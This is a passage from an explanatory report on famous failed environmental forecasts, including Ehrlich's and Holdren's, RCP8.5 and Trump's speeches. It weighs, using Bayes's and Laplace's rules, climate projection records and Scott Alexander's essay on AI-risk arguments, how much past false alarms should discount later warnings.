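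The Senate Commerce Committee questioned Holdren on 12 February. The same day, Bradley (2009), in *John Holdren Told “Not to Make News” at his Confirmation Hearing*, challenged Holdren's motives by quoting Ehrlich, whom he called Holdren's mentor. Bradley thought the quotations revealed a "totalitarian mindset" that also lay behind Holdren's views.

Senator David Vitter of Louisiana raised both old forecasts, and Physics Today called his questions the only friction in the hearing. He asked whether the 1971 statement had been a responsible prediction. Holdren answered that nearly four decades had taught him that "predictions about the future are difficult". Vitter then asked whether he stood by the forecast of a billion deaths. Holdren replied that he "wouldn't have called it a prediction then" and would not call it one now. He added that he thought it unlikely to happen.

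*The Doomsday Bias*, from the free-market think tank the Competitive Enterprise Institute, gives a less kind account of the exchange. It says Holdren first "dissembled" and then, when Vitter persisted, "dug in" and said that a billion deaths by 2020 was "still a possibility". The two accounts are compatible, since an event can be both unlikely and possible, but they leave very different impressions of Holdren.

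Watts Up With That?'s *John 'Halloween' Holdren Remembered* (2026), an article on a blog that disputes mainstream climate science, quotes the forecast at greater length. Ehrlich wrote the sentence, in a book published in 1986. It begins "As University of California physicist John Holdren has said, it is possible that" and puts the number of deaths at "as many as a billion". By 2009 the columnist had turned this possibility into an expectation, and Vitter presented it to Holdren as his own prediction. Holdren was right to object, but a claim that something "could" kill "as many as" a billion people can never turn out false, so it is a poor guide to what will happen. The 1971 statement is better evidence for his critics because it had a deadline and the words "almost certain", and he did not try to defend it.

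Holdren did offer senators a different way to judge a warning. According to the U.S. Senate's record of the hearing, the committee's chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV, asked how to choose when scientists disagree. Holdren, who did not mention the outcome of his own earlier bet, said that policymakers "should bet with the odds", meaning that they should follow the view of most of the researchers who had studied the question.

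The old forecasts did Holdren no visible harm. Legal Planet's *Still waiting on Lubchenco and Holdren* (2009) reported that no significant opposition had emerged at the hearing. The nomination then stalled for some weeks, but the Washington Post traced the delay to a Democrat, Robert Menendez, who wanted leverage in a dispute about Cuba. The Senate confirmed Holdren on 19 March, together with the new head of the government's ocean and weather agency and some Coast Guard officers, according to the Congressional Record (2009). Watts Up With That? was still using the forecast of a billion deaths against him at Halloween in 2026.

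### *Population Bombed!* and the lists

*Population Bombed!* (2018), by Pierre Desrochers and Joanna Szurmak, makes the fullest case for doubting climate warnings because they are the same kind of claim as the failed predictions. Desrochers and Szurmak later scored the fifteen bets that Simon had declined. The Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British think tank that opposes most climate policy, published the book. Lockitch (2019) reviewed it warmly for the Ayn Rand Institute in *"Population Bombed!" Challenges Fears of Overpopulation, Climate Change*.

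Ehrlich and others liked to compare humanity to bacteria in a dish that multiply until the food is gone and then die. Desrochers and Szurmak reply that people differ from bacteria because they trade over long distances, pass on knowledge and combine old inventions into new ones. They add to Simon's argument about substitution that competing firms have good reasons to turn waste into something they can sell. American farmers now grow five times as much corn on the same land or less. Desrochers and Szurmak conclude that much recent environmental thinking is "nothing more than a repackaging of long-debunked arguments". They complain that climate alarm, like the alarm about population, relies on theory and "computer-generated scenarios" instead of records of actual harm.

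They also say that they did not set out to review the science or economics of climate change. Their case therefore depends on how closely warming resembles famine and scarcity. The resemblance fails at the same point as Simon's mechanism, because firms can sell only a tiny part of the carbon dioxide they emit. Their other argument is stronger and does not depend on Ehrlich's failed predictions. Coal, oil and gas have made possible the houses, roads and warning systems that protect people from storms and droughts, so cutting fossil fuel use too fast could leave people in more danger.

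Lockitch was disappointed only by the book's psychological explanation of why pessimists persist. He thinks environmentalists' "actual goal is not, in fact, to promote human well-being" but to keep people from touching nature. He gives no evidence that individual climate scientists have this goal.

He opens his review with a newer warning, from the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, that the world will end in 12 years "if we don't address climate change". Taken literally, this is a conditional warning with a deadline of about 2031. People who list failed predictions tend to leave out the "if", so the warning is likely to appear in their lists whatever anyone does about the climate.

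The best known of these lists is probably *Wrong Again: 50 Years of Failed Eco-pocalyptic Predictions*, which Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy compiled for the Competitive Enterprise Institute in September 2019. It consists largely of old newspaper cuttings in date order. The first, from 1967, reports Ehrlich's forecast of famine by 1975. Later ones concern a new ice age, acid rain, drowned islands and an Arctic without summer ice. This arrangement makes the forecasts look like one long error, although they came from different people and had quite different grounds, from the considered view of a research group to one person's remark to a reporter.

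*A Skeptic's Guide to Environmental Alarmism* (Defant, 2026), published in *Skeptic* magazine in October, is a more recent list. Its topics include population, resources, global cooling, sea level, polar bears and wildfires. The entry on Ehrlich is better than most because it quotes his real famine forecast and leaves out the 65 million American deaths from his fiction. But Defant also includes Ehrlich's 2018 opinion that the best size for the human population would be 1.5 to 2 billion. Later events can't prove that wrong, because it is not a prediction.

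Nobody seems to have counted how often writers bring up failed predictions to dispute climate warnings. The closest measurement is in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (2021). Travis Coan and colleagues trained a program to sort paragraphs by the claim they contained, and ran it on about 250,000 documents published since 1998 by conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs. Attacks on the reliability of climate scientists and the climate movement were among the most common claims, especially on the blogs. Think tanks wrote more about the cost and futility of climate policies. The attacks on reliability included complaints about alarmism, but also accusations of fraud, bias and religious zeal, so the study doesn't show how many relied on failed predictions by Ehrlich or others like him.

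### Trump at Davos and at the United Nations

President Donald Trump made the case against climate warnings at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2020. Climate Home News' *Trump criticises ‘prophets of doom’ in Davos and touts fossil fuels* quotes him as saying that the world must reject "the perennial prophets of doom". In a longer extract in the World Economic Forum's *At Davos, Trump urges the world to ignore the 'prophets of doom'* (2020), Trump called the alarmists "the heirs of yesterday's foolish fortune tellers", who had predicted an overpopulation crisis in the 1960s, mass starvation in the 1970s and "an end of oil in the 1990s". He said they always wanted "absolute power to dominate, transform and control every aspect of our lives".

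The word "heirs" let Trump link the climate scientists of 2020 to the people who had made the old predictions, without claiming that the scientists had made those predictions themselves. It also meant he did not need to say what the scientists were predicting. Climate Home News noticed that he never used the words "climate change" or "global warming", although climate was a main theme of the meeting. His example of mass starvation in the 1970s was a real prediction by Ehrlich, but his example of the end of oil in the 1990s was the misreading of *The Limits to Growth* that Bailey had made popular.

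The Swedish activist Greta Thunberg also spoke in Davos that day, at a session called "Averting a climate apocalypse". She warned that at current emissions the world had eight years left to limit warming to 1.5°C. She had divided the remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people could still emit within that limit, by annual emissions. The MIT team had made the same calculation for copper, whose reserves then grew. Scientists have also revised the carbon budget, but it does not grow when the price of coal rises, as mineral reserves can when their prices rise.

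At the United Nations on 23 September 2025, Trump called climate change the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world", as reported in Axios' *"Greatest con job"* (2025). He said that the predictions of "the United Nations and many others" had all been wrong and that "stupid people" had made them. According to The Independent's *Trump blasts climate change 'con job' at UN General Assembly*, he had first quoted several UN officials' old warnings. According to a social media summary reproduced by Samaa TV (2025), two of these were a 1982 UN warning that climate change would cause a catastrophe by 2000, as irreversible as nuclear war, and a 1989 UN warning that whole nations would vanish within a decade.

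Both warnings were real, but neither was quite what this summary suggests. In 1982 Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN's environment programme, said that the world would face an environmental catastrophe by the end of the century if governments kept to their present policies. He was speaking about the environment in general. No catastrophe comparable to a nuclear war had happened by 2000, and governments had not changed their policies enough to explain why, so Trump could fairly count this warning as a failure. In 1989 Noel Brown, an official of the same programme, told the Associated Press that rising seas could wipe out entire nations "if the global warming trend is not reversed by the year 2000". The year 2000 was his deadline for reversing the trend, and he did not say when the nations would disappear. The trend was not reversed, but without a date for the disappearances, his warning has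 neither come true nor failed.

Trump also complained that the warnings kept changing. "It used to be global cooling," he said, according to E&E News' *‘Con,’ ‘scam,’ ‘hoax’*, and he dated that scare to the 1920s and 1930s. Critics usually date it to the 1970s, when some newspapers ran stories about a coming ice age. In 1938 the engineer Guy Callendar was already arguing that carbon dioxide had begun to warm the planet. With the term "climate change", Trump added, "no matter what happens, you are involved in that". He was reasonable to worry about warnings so vague that any weather confirms them, but climate scientists had specifically predicted that the planet would get warmer, and 2024 was the hottest year on record.

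### RCP8.5

In 2026 critics thought a scenario called RCP8.5 was a failed forecast by climate scientists themselves, which they could cite instead of Ehrlich's predictions.

Climate modellers can calculate the effects of a given amount of greenhouse gas, but they cannot work out from physics how much people will emit, so they run their models on scenarios. In 2011 research groups published four scenarios, called representative concentration pathways (RCPs). Each is numbered by its radiative forcing in 2100, a measure of how far human activity has shifted the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it. In RCP8.5 the shift is 8.5 watts per square metre, equivalent to a rise of about 3.5% in the roughly 240 watts of sunlight that the Earth absorbs per square metre.

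RCP8.5 was the highest of the four pathways. Its designers assumed that governments did nothing about the climate, that population grew to about 12 billion, and that coal use rose about fivefold by 2100. Carbon dioxide emissions in the scenario roughly tripled over the same period. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, a Carbon Brief article, explain that the designers chose it to represent about the 90th percentile of forcing among published scenarios without climate policy.

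These assumptions seemed more plausible in 2011 than they do now. Over the previous ten years, emissions had risen by 30% and coal use by nearly 50%, and clean power was still expensive in most countries. Emissions stayed fairly close to RCP8.5 for some years. Then their growth slowed, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the middle scenarios.

Climate modellers replace their scenarios every few years. Work on the latest set began in 2023, and a group led by Detlef van Vuuren of Utrecht University published seven new scenarios on 7 April 2026. The group wrote that emissions as high as those of RCP8.5's successor "have become implausible", because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. The lowest of the old scenarios has also become unrealistic because emissions have not fallen.

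| Scenario or path | Warming above pre-industrial levels |
|---|---|
| RCP8.5 (2011) | 4.3°C by 2081–2100, likely range 3.2 to 5.4°C |
| SSP5-8.5, its successor (2017) | 4.4°C by 2081–2100, very likely range 3.3 to 5.7°C |
| Highest new scenario (2026) | About 3.3°C in 2100, range 2.5 to 4.4°C |
| Path the world is on, according to van Vuuren | 2.5 to 3°C by 2100 |
| Lowest new scenario (2026) | Peaks at about 1.7°C, then falls to around 1.5°C by 2100 |

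On 16 May Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on his social network and wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had "just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He added that Democrats had used climate activism to scare Americans and to pay for "bogus research programs". He presumably meant the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. The IPCC had not written the new paper and does not own the scenarios. Several newspapers and websites nevertheless took up the story. The *Australian* said scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts", though other scientists and the public had been able to comment on the new scenarios before publication.

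The scientists' main reply was that nobody had made a forecast. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe said in FactCheck.org's *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* that "scenarios are not predictions" but "what-if" pictures of the future. Van Vuuren compared them with the times at which a driver might arrive. A driver sensibly allows for a traffic jam before setting out, and the range of likely arrival times narrows later in the journey, when the jam has either happened or not. The scientists' reply is correct about the figure of 4.3°C, which was a projection of what would follow from certain emissions. The world will not emit that much, so the projection remains untested, and Trump was mistaken to call it wrong.

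Trump's own administration had described the scenario more accurately a year earlier. An executive order of May 2025 on "gold-standard science" called RCP8.5 a "worst-case scenario" and said that government agencies had misled people by presenting it as likely. The order noted that the scenario required more coal than miners could ever recover, by some estimates. That was an odd argument from this side of the debate, since Simon and Bailey had spent years explaining that such estimates grow whenever people want more of a mineral. The better reason to doubt RCP8.5 is that cheap solar and wind power gave people a substitute for coal, which is an argument Simon would have liked.

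The Energy Department went further than the order in a 2025 report by five researchers known for their contrarian views. The government wanted to use the report to justify withdrawing the "endangerment finding", the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases in the United States. More than 85 scientists objected that the researchers had picked out high scenarios and treated them as "failed predictions" to argue that the dangers of climate change were exaggerated. The Environmental Protection Agency withdrew the finding anyway in February 2026. According to FactCheck.org, the agency said that concerns raised by commenters had led it to stop relying on the report.

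### What the critics of RCP8.5 got right

Many researchers and journalists had treated RCP8.5 as a forecast for more than a decade before Trump did. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who accepts that climate change is real and serious, had called for years for the scenario to be retired. In *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, Pielke (2026) compares its users to a meteorologist who gives people planning a picnic a flawless forecast of tomorrow's weather on Mars.

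By his count, RCP8.5 accounted for more than half of all references to the four scenarios in the US government's 2018 climate assessment, and for nearly 60% in an IPCC report on the oceans and ice. Researchers were publishing about 20 studies a day that used it in early 2020, and about 30 a day in 2026, while its designers were retiring it, including studies that used its successor. These counts measure how prominent the scenario was, not how often anyone misused it. A study of what extreme warming would do to a coral reef needs an extreme scenario, but a newspaper misuses that study if it reports the result as what will happen to the reef "on current trends".

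Pielke explains how this happened without supposing that anyone was dishonest. Modellers used to wait for economists and demographers to describe a possible future society, then start from its emissions. From 2005, to save time, they started from forcing levels and left others to work out later what sort of society might produce them, so for some years nobody had to ask whether 8.5 watts was plausible. RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four scenarios that assumed no climate policy, so researchers who wanted to show what policy could achieve had no other baseline. Its designers had warned that it "cannot be used as a no-climate-policy reference scenario for the other RCPs", because different groups had built the four with different assumptions, but many researchers used it that way anyway. Extreme scenarios also produce large, clear effects, which suit scientific journals, university press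 offices and reporters.

McSweeney and colleagues agree that some papers wrongly called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Van Vuuren told them that it had "never been a likely outcome". Pielke replies that the scenario's own creators had used that label. If he is right, the confusion began with its designers, which weakens the defence that scenarios are not predictions. Opponents turned the conditional calculation in *The Limits to Growth* into a prediction, but people who were worried about the climate did much to turn RCP8.5 into one. Trump's post was a cruder version of what they had been telling the public.

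Climate scientists also disagree about whether RCP8.5 was ever possible. Chris Smith, who helped write the new scenarios, says that it wasn't implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". On this view the world heeded the warning and changed course, as India and the United States did in 1966. Pielke thinks it was implausible from the start, and points out that the computer models behind the other three scenarios could not reach 8.5 watts under any assumptions. Three climate scientists, including Zeke Hausfather, who co-wrote the Carbon Brief article, took a middle position in a blog post of 18 May. They wrote that a tripling of emissions "may never have been particularly plausible", but that a doubling was plausible and that avoiding it is a real achievement. This seems the fairest reading, because it credits climate policy and cheap solar panels with part of the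 improvement and attributes the rest to a starting point that was too high.

The retirement of RCP8.5 changes less than either Trump or some of his opponents suggested. Warming of 2.5 to 3°C would still do great damage, and Pielke says that his long-standing arguments for climate policy still hold. Van Vuuren adds that temperatures have recently risen faster than in the scenarios. If the climate is more sensitive to greenhouse gases than modellers assumed, warming could still pass 4°C with lower emissions. Van Vuuren is citing a measurement that other people can check, and he says that nobody yet knows what it means, though readers may be suspicious if they remember that Ehrlich answered his critics by saying he had been too optimistic.

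### The quarrel over Ehrlich's obituaries

Ehrlich's death in March 2026 prompted both sides to argue about his legacy. In its obituary, the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences said that *The Population Bomb* had "predicted dire consequences" and called him a giant in his field. Danny Dorling, whose obituary of him appeared in *Nature* a week after the death, thought Ehrlich's emphasis on population above all else had influenced oppressive policies. A Washington Examiner columnist called Ehrlich a "false prophet" and named Al Gore, Greta Thunberg and the climatologist Michael Mann among his "progeny". Gore had praised the book as "seminal", but Mann was two years old when it came out and Thunberg was born in 2003. The Ayn Rand Institute republished Lockitch's review to mark the death.

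Ehrlich's admirers also connected the two subjects. In its June magazine, Population Connection (2026), the group he co-founded as Zero Population Growth, printed his remark that the world had not solved the population problem but "just financed it with a credit card issued by the atmosphere". He meant that farmers had fed everyone with the help of fossil fuels, and that the harm would come later as climate change. The argument has some basis, since making fertiliser takes a lot of natural gas. But it also recasts the famine that did not happen as a harm still to come, and it invites a comparison between failed famine predictions and climate warnings that most climate scientists would rather avoid.

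The tribute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) reopened the argument in November. Demsas reports that it called Ehrlich a "visionary", dwelt on his work on butterflies and gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph. She compared it with the journal's tributes to other scientists whose work people had since been able to check. In 1971 Stephen Hawking predicted what would happen when two black holes merged, and in 2025 physicists observed a merger that matched his prediction. Most of Daniel Kahneman's classic experiments on how people judge risk gave the same results when others repeated them forty years later. Demsas thought Ehrlich's forecasts deserved the same examination, and she credited him with making them specific enough to be proved wrong.

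Others were angrier. Bolt (2026), in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, reported the news on Townhall, a conservative site, on 1 December. A day later, Watts Up With That? published Rotter's (2026) attack, *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human*. Rotter complained, in coarser language than this, that at some point in the last 25 years Ehrlich could simply have said, "I was wrong. Thank God I was wrong."

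## Whether a failed prediction is evidence against the next warning

Even if Ehrlich had admitted his mistake, as Rotter wanted, people would still have had to decide how much to believe the next scientist who forecast a disaster. Critics tend to name a few failed predictions and move straight on to climate or AI without spending much time on this question.

A better argument would be that the forecasts of famine and exhausted mines made around 1970 nearly all erred in the same direction, even though the forecasters worked on different subjects with different tools. They counted what people were using up and gave too little weight to how people would respond to scarcity. Farmers planted better seed, manufacturers replaced tin with aluminium and plastic, and couples had fewer children. If the mistakes had been random, about half of the forecasts would have been too optimistic. A shared error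 suggests a shared fault in the method, and a new forecast made in the same way probably has the same fault. It therefore deserves less confidence, even before anyone can name the invention or change of habit that will prove it wrong. In 1980, Simon had a reason to expect that something would replace tin, although he did not know what.

This is a good argument against forecasts that leave out adaptation. How much it counts against other warnings depends on what they have in common with the failed ones.

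### One forecaster and one miss

Imagine 200 forecasters, half of them reliable, who each predict a famine by a stated year. Suppose that a reliable forecaster misses with such a prediction 20% of the time and an unreliable one 95% of the time. After the deadline, 20 reliable and 95 unreliable forecasters have missed, 115 in all. So if all you know about a forecaster is that he missed, the chance that he is reliable is 20 in 115, or about 17%, down from 50%. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

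P(reliable | miss) = (0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

After one miss, the chance that Ehrlich's next prediction of this kind will come true falls from 42.5% to 18%. A second independent miss would cut the chance that he is reliable to about 4%. On these figures, it was sensible to stop listening to him about famine after 1980.

The result depends heavily on how confident the prediction was. A perfectly reliable forecaster who gave a famine one chance in five would still see no famine 80% of the time. One such miss would lower the chance that he was reliable only from 50% to 46%. Ehrlich lost so much credibility because he had written that hundreds of millions "are going to" starve.

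Now suppose the next warning comes from someone else, who uses different data and a different method. Say there is one chance in ten that she shares whatever made the first forecaster reliable or unreliable, and that otherwise his record has no bearing on hers. The chance that she is reliable is then 0.1 × 17% + 0.9 × 50%, or about 47%, three percentage points lower than before his miss. If the chance that she shares it were nine in ten, hers would fall to 21%, nearly as low as his. Nine in ten may be about right for the researchers who readjusted World3 in 2023, since they kept the original model's structure.

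Losing all trust in a forecaster does not make the disaster he predicts less likely. A smoke alarm that goes off at random is not evidence for or against a fire. People who stop believing a forecaster should judge the risk by the other evidence, but some critics go further and treat his warning as a reason to think the disaster is unlikely.

### Twenty failed warnings

Many people ask how often warnings of this kind have come true, rather than trying to judge individual forecasters. The set of past cases they use is called a reference class, and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple rule for turning it into a probability. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it will happen next time at (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After 20 warnings that all failed, the chance that the next one will come true is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%.

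Laplace began by assuming that every long-run success rate p, from 0 to 1, was equally likely. A rate of p produces 20 failures in a row with probability (1 − p)²⁰, so low rates fit the record better and get more weight. The weighted average of p is:

∫ p(1 − p)²⁰ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)²⁰ dp = (1 ÷ 462) ÷ (1 ÷ 21) = 1 ÷ 22

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

If a disaster has a 4.5% chance of happening, a precaution certain to prevent it is worth paying for whenever the damage would be more than about 22 times the cost. Preventing a $1 trillion loss would justify spending up to about $45 billion. But the cost has to include any harm the precaution does, which Ehrlich left out of his own wager. A small chance of famine could justify storing grain or breeding wheat, but not forced sterilisation.

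The 4.5% figure also depends on which warnings go into the class. The counts in this table are invented to show how much that choice can change the figure.

| Reference class | Warnings | Came true | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of mass famine or exhausted minerals | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| The same forecasts, counting those that relied on one another only once | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| The original 20, plus 10 warnings of epidemics and wars | 30 | 5 | 19% |
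| Every prophecy of the end of the world | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |

Each of these classes is defensible. Merging forecasts that relied on one another makes sense because they were not separate trials. Ehrlich's forecast for India relied on Ewell and Bean, so if they were wrong he was likely to be wrong too. Someone who fears AI will prefer a class that includes epidemics and wars, while someone who finds the fear absurd will prefer one made up largely of prophets' predictions. People who argue about forecasts call this "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer the other's class with one of its own. Laplace's rule can't settle the argument. With no past cases, it gives a chance of 1 in 2, which is a strange starting estimate for the probability that the world will end.

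The rule also treats the trials as alike, so each failed prediction raises the estimated chance that the next one will fail. But some dangers grow with each trial. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a person who takes larger and larger doses of an untested drug while a friend keeps warning him to stop. He takes 100 milligrams, then 250, then 500, and is fine each time. He decides the friend is a fraud, takes 1,000 and dies.

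Suppose that the fatal dose was equally likely to be any amount up to 1,000 milligrams. The risk of the first dose was then 10%. As he survived each dose and the friend's warnings kept failing, the risk of the next dose rose to 17% at 250 milligrams, 33% at 500, and 100% at 1,000. Laplace's rule would have given a lower risk for each successive dose, and only 20% for the last.

Alexander concludes that if something will happen eventually, saying that it might happen now does not count as a failed prediction. That is fair to the friend, who said only that each dose might be unsafe. *The Limits to Growth* describes a danger of this kind, with industry growing towards a fixed limit, and Ehrlich described another when he compared Simon to a man falling past the tenth floor. But Alexander's argument doesn't defend Ehrlich's famine forecast, in which Ehrlich said "will" and named a decade. The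 argument also depends on there being a fatal dose, and Simon denied that resources had an equivalent limit. It would also allow anyone who says only "might" to keep warning forever without damaging his reputation.

### What the lists leave out

Every prediction of human extinction that has reached its date has failed. This would be true even if the forecasters were quite good, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

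Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculate how far this can mislead people who estimate risks from their own history. Their example is a natural disaster, such as an enormous volcanic eruption, with a 50% chance of happening in a million years and a 10% chance that humanity survives it. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, and people survive in only five of the other 50. That leaves 55 worlds with people, of which only five, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The real risk was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, nobody would find one in their past, however high the risk.

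Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, make the same point about disasters that would destroy the Earth. They address the problem by using the ages of planets and the Earth's fairly late formation, which do not depend on our survival in the same way. They conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that natural disasters of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. The estimated risk can therefore still be very low after correcting for survival, but people need better evidence for it than the fact that they are still here. The ages of planets cannot provide that evidence for dangers that humans create.

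The survival problem applies only to warnings that everyone, or nearly everyone, will die. It does not excuse the forecasts of the 1970s, because if hundreds of millions of people had starved, billions of others would have noticed.

None of the lists of failed predictions shows how often warnings come true, because someone who collects only failures can list 50 of them whether forecasters made 50 predictions or 5,000. Compilers also leave out reassurances that failed, such as Bailey's own forecast of world population, which was too low.

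In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner went through 88 cases that various writers had described as needless regulation of imaginary risks. (This Hansen is Steffen Foss Hansen, not the climate scientist James Hansen.) Most of the cases came from a handful of authors, including Steven Milloy, who later helped to compile the Competitive Enterprise Institute's list of failed predictions. Hansen and Tickner found only four real false alarms:

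- the American swine flu campaign of 1976
- the sweetener saccharin
- food irradiation
- a blight of maize in the southern United States

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. One was acid rain, which is also on the Competitive Enterprise Institute's list. It had damaged spruce and fir forests high in the mountains of the eastern United States. Scientists had not settled the question for roughly another third.

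Hansen and Tickner's definition helps explain why they found so few false alarms. To count, a case needed government regulation and strong evidence that the risk did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many parents, but it is not among the four because no government regulated the vaccine in response. The study therefore shows how unreliable such lists can be, but it does not show that false alarms are rare. Its publisher, the European Environment Agency, had earlier published a volume of cases in which people ignored early warnings. While preparing that volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and got none they thought suitable.

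### How projections of warming turned out

Researchers can avoid this kind of selection by deciding which forecasts to include before checking how they turned out. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues did this for global warming in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both the Earth's temperature and the carbon dioxide in the air, and found 14 projections in 11 papers. They added three from IPCC reports, then compared each of the 17 projections with the temperatures that followed its publication, up to 2017 or the year the projection ended.

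Ten of the 17 projections matched the measured warming within the margin of error. Four projected too much warming and three too little. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no change, the average score was 0.69, and none scored below 0.19. Some of the projections date from the early 1970s, when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades.

A projection of warming can go wrong because its physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than expected. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also compared the amount of warming each model produced for a given change in forcing, the shift in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases cause. On this test, 14 of the 17 models matched observations. Although almost any failed forecast looks better once somebody corrects its assumptions, this correction used measurements of what actually happened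 and could also count against a model. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell got the temperature right only because its errors cancelled out, and it failed this test. Errors also cancelled out in several other early models, which left out the time that the oceans take to warm up, making them too hot, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, making them too cool. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, calls the most accurate early projection, from 1972, "somewhat fortuitous".

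Three of the 17 projections came from two people who also took part in the disputes over Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth*. William Nordhaus, who had criticized Forrester's world model for its lack of data, published a projection in 1977 that showed too much warming but passed once Hausfather and colleagues corrected for forcing. Stephen Schneider, who later joined Ehrlich in offering Simon 15 bets, co-wrote the other two. In 1971 he and Ichtiaque Rasool projected far too little warming because their model was much too insensitive to carbon dioxide, and their projection had the lowest temperature score of the 17. In 1981 he and another colleague projected too much warming, but that projection also passed after the correction. If Schneider's worst failure were used to judge his later warnings, it would suggest that they were too mild.

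The best-known projection is the one James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988. His middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, overstated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%. Much of the error came from overestimating methane and the industrial gases that contain chlorine or fluorine. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, starts slightly earlier, in 1984, and puts the actual warming since then at 0.23°C per decade. Hansen's high, middle and low scenarios gave 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15°C, so by this measure the middle one was about a quarter too high.

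Newer climate models have not always matched observed warming better than older ones. Hausfather's *Comparing climate models with observations* (The Climate Brink, December 2025) finds that models from around 2004 match the warming since 1970 almost exactly, while the average of the latest generation runs nearly a quarter too fast. This is an easier test than the 17 projections faced, because much of the period was already over when the modellers ran these models. Some of the latest models are far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than earlier ones. But the world has warmed by about 0.4°C per decade over the past 15 years, faster than the older models projected. Hausfather thinks that natural variation explains part of this and that it is too early to tell which models are right. IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more* reports that some researchers object to the IPCC discounting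 the hottest models based on past temperatures, because those temperatures reflect natural swings such as La Niña as well as the long-term trend.

Still, this is a good record. Applied to the 17 projections as separate trials, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 58% chance of matching the measured temperature, or 79% after correcting for forcing. Both figures are too precise because the models share much of their physics, but they are far above 4.5%.

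Forecasts of social collapse have done much worse than climate projections. The catastrophes that Ehrlich and Holdren, and later Tolba, warned of for the end of the twentieth century did not happen. Nobody seems to have collected such forecasts as systematically as Hausfather and colleagues collected climate projections, so their success rate is unknown, but successes are hard to find. The likely reason is that a famine depends on how farmers, traders and governments respond to the threat, whereas carbon dioxide absorbs heat regardless of what people expect.

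The climate projections support this explanation. Most overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be in the air, and some had it rising up to twice as fast as it did. The modelers were better at physics than at predicting what people would do, and they tended to expect too much pollution, as did the people who later treated RCP8.5 as a forecast. The critics' lesson from the 1970s is therefore a reason to doubt forecasts of high emissions and forecasts of damage that assume people will not adapt, but not estimates of how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes.

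Some climate scientists have also made failed forecasts of nature, using methods that involved no physics. In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, Gavin Schmidt (2019) criticises two researchers who predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s by extending a curve, much as von Foerster had done with population. Schmidt, a co-author of the study of the 17 projections, thinks scientists can rule out some popular catastrophe scenarios, such as a sudden release of enough methane to change the global climate. He says scientists know they don't understand the collapse of social systems well enough. He also points out that nobody predicted the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, although chemists knew the relevant reactions in theory.

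### Scott Alexander and the coffee argument

In 2024 Alexander wrote an essay on Astral Codex Ten about people who dismiss AI risk by citing an earlier fear that did not come true. They usually cite overpopulation or global cooling, but a social media thread about coffee, which kings and queens had once thought dangerous, prompted the essay. Alexander compares the argument to saying that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

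Alexander looks for a better argument behind the overpopulation example. Perhaps people mean that most technologies turn out well, but overpopulation isn't a technology. Perhaps they mean that the world never ends, but the people who feared overpopulation did not say that everyone would die, and mass deaths do happen, as in the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. Or perhaps the example is meant to remind listeners of many other false alarms. Alexander replies that listeners could just as easily remember dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid painkiller OxyContin. This argument would need evidence that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has shown this or could. Hansen and Tickner's study of 88 cases tried to count only the false alarms, in one field, and even that count depended on how a false alarm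 was defined.

He also considers whether one example might be a small piece of evidence that adds to others. This depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose 100 factors matter in a war, and someone who wants Russia to win reports that it has good tanks. You learn only that Russia is ahead on at least one of the 100, which you could have guessed. The tanks would count for a little more if he had picked the factor at random, but people who mention coffee did not pick their example that way.

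Alexander then admits he once enjoyed a similar argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. Rutherford's mistake is no better evidence that superintelligent AI is possible than the coffee example is that AI is safe. Alexander ends by saying he still doesn't understand what people who use the coffee argument are thinking.

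One commenter on Astral Codex Ten proposed a rule that most threats come to nothing when the people describing them gain from being believed. This rule is more useful than the coffee story because it gives a reason a warning could be unreliable. It also applies to companies that profit from reassuring people.

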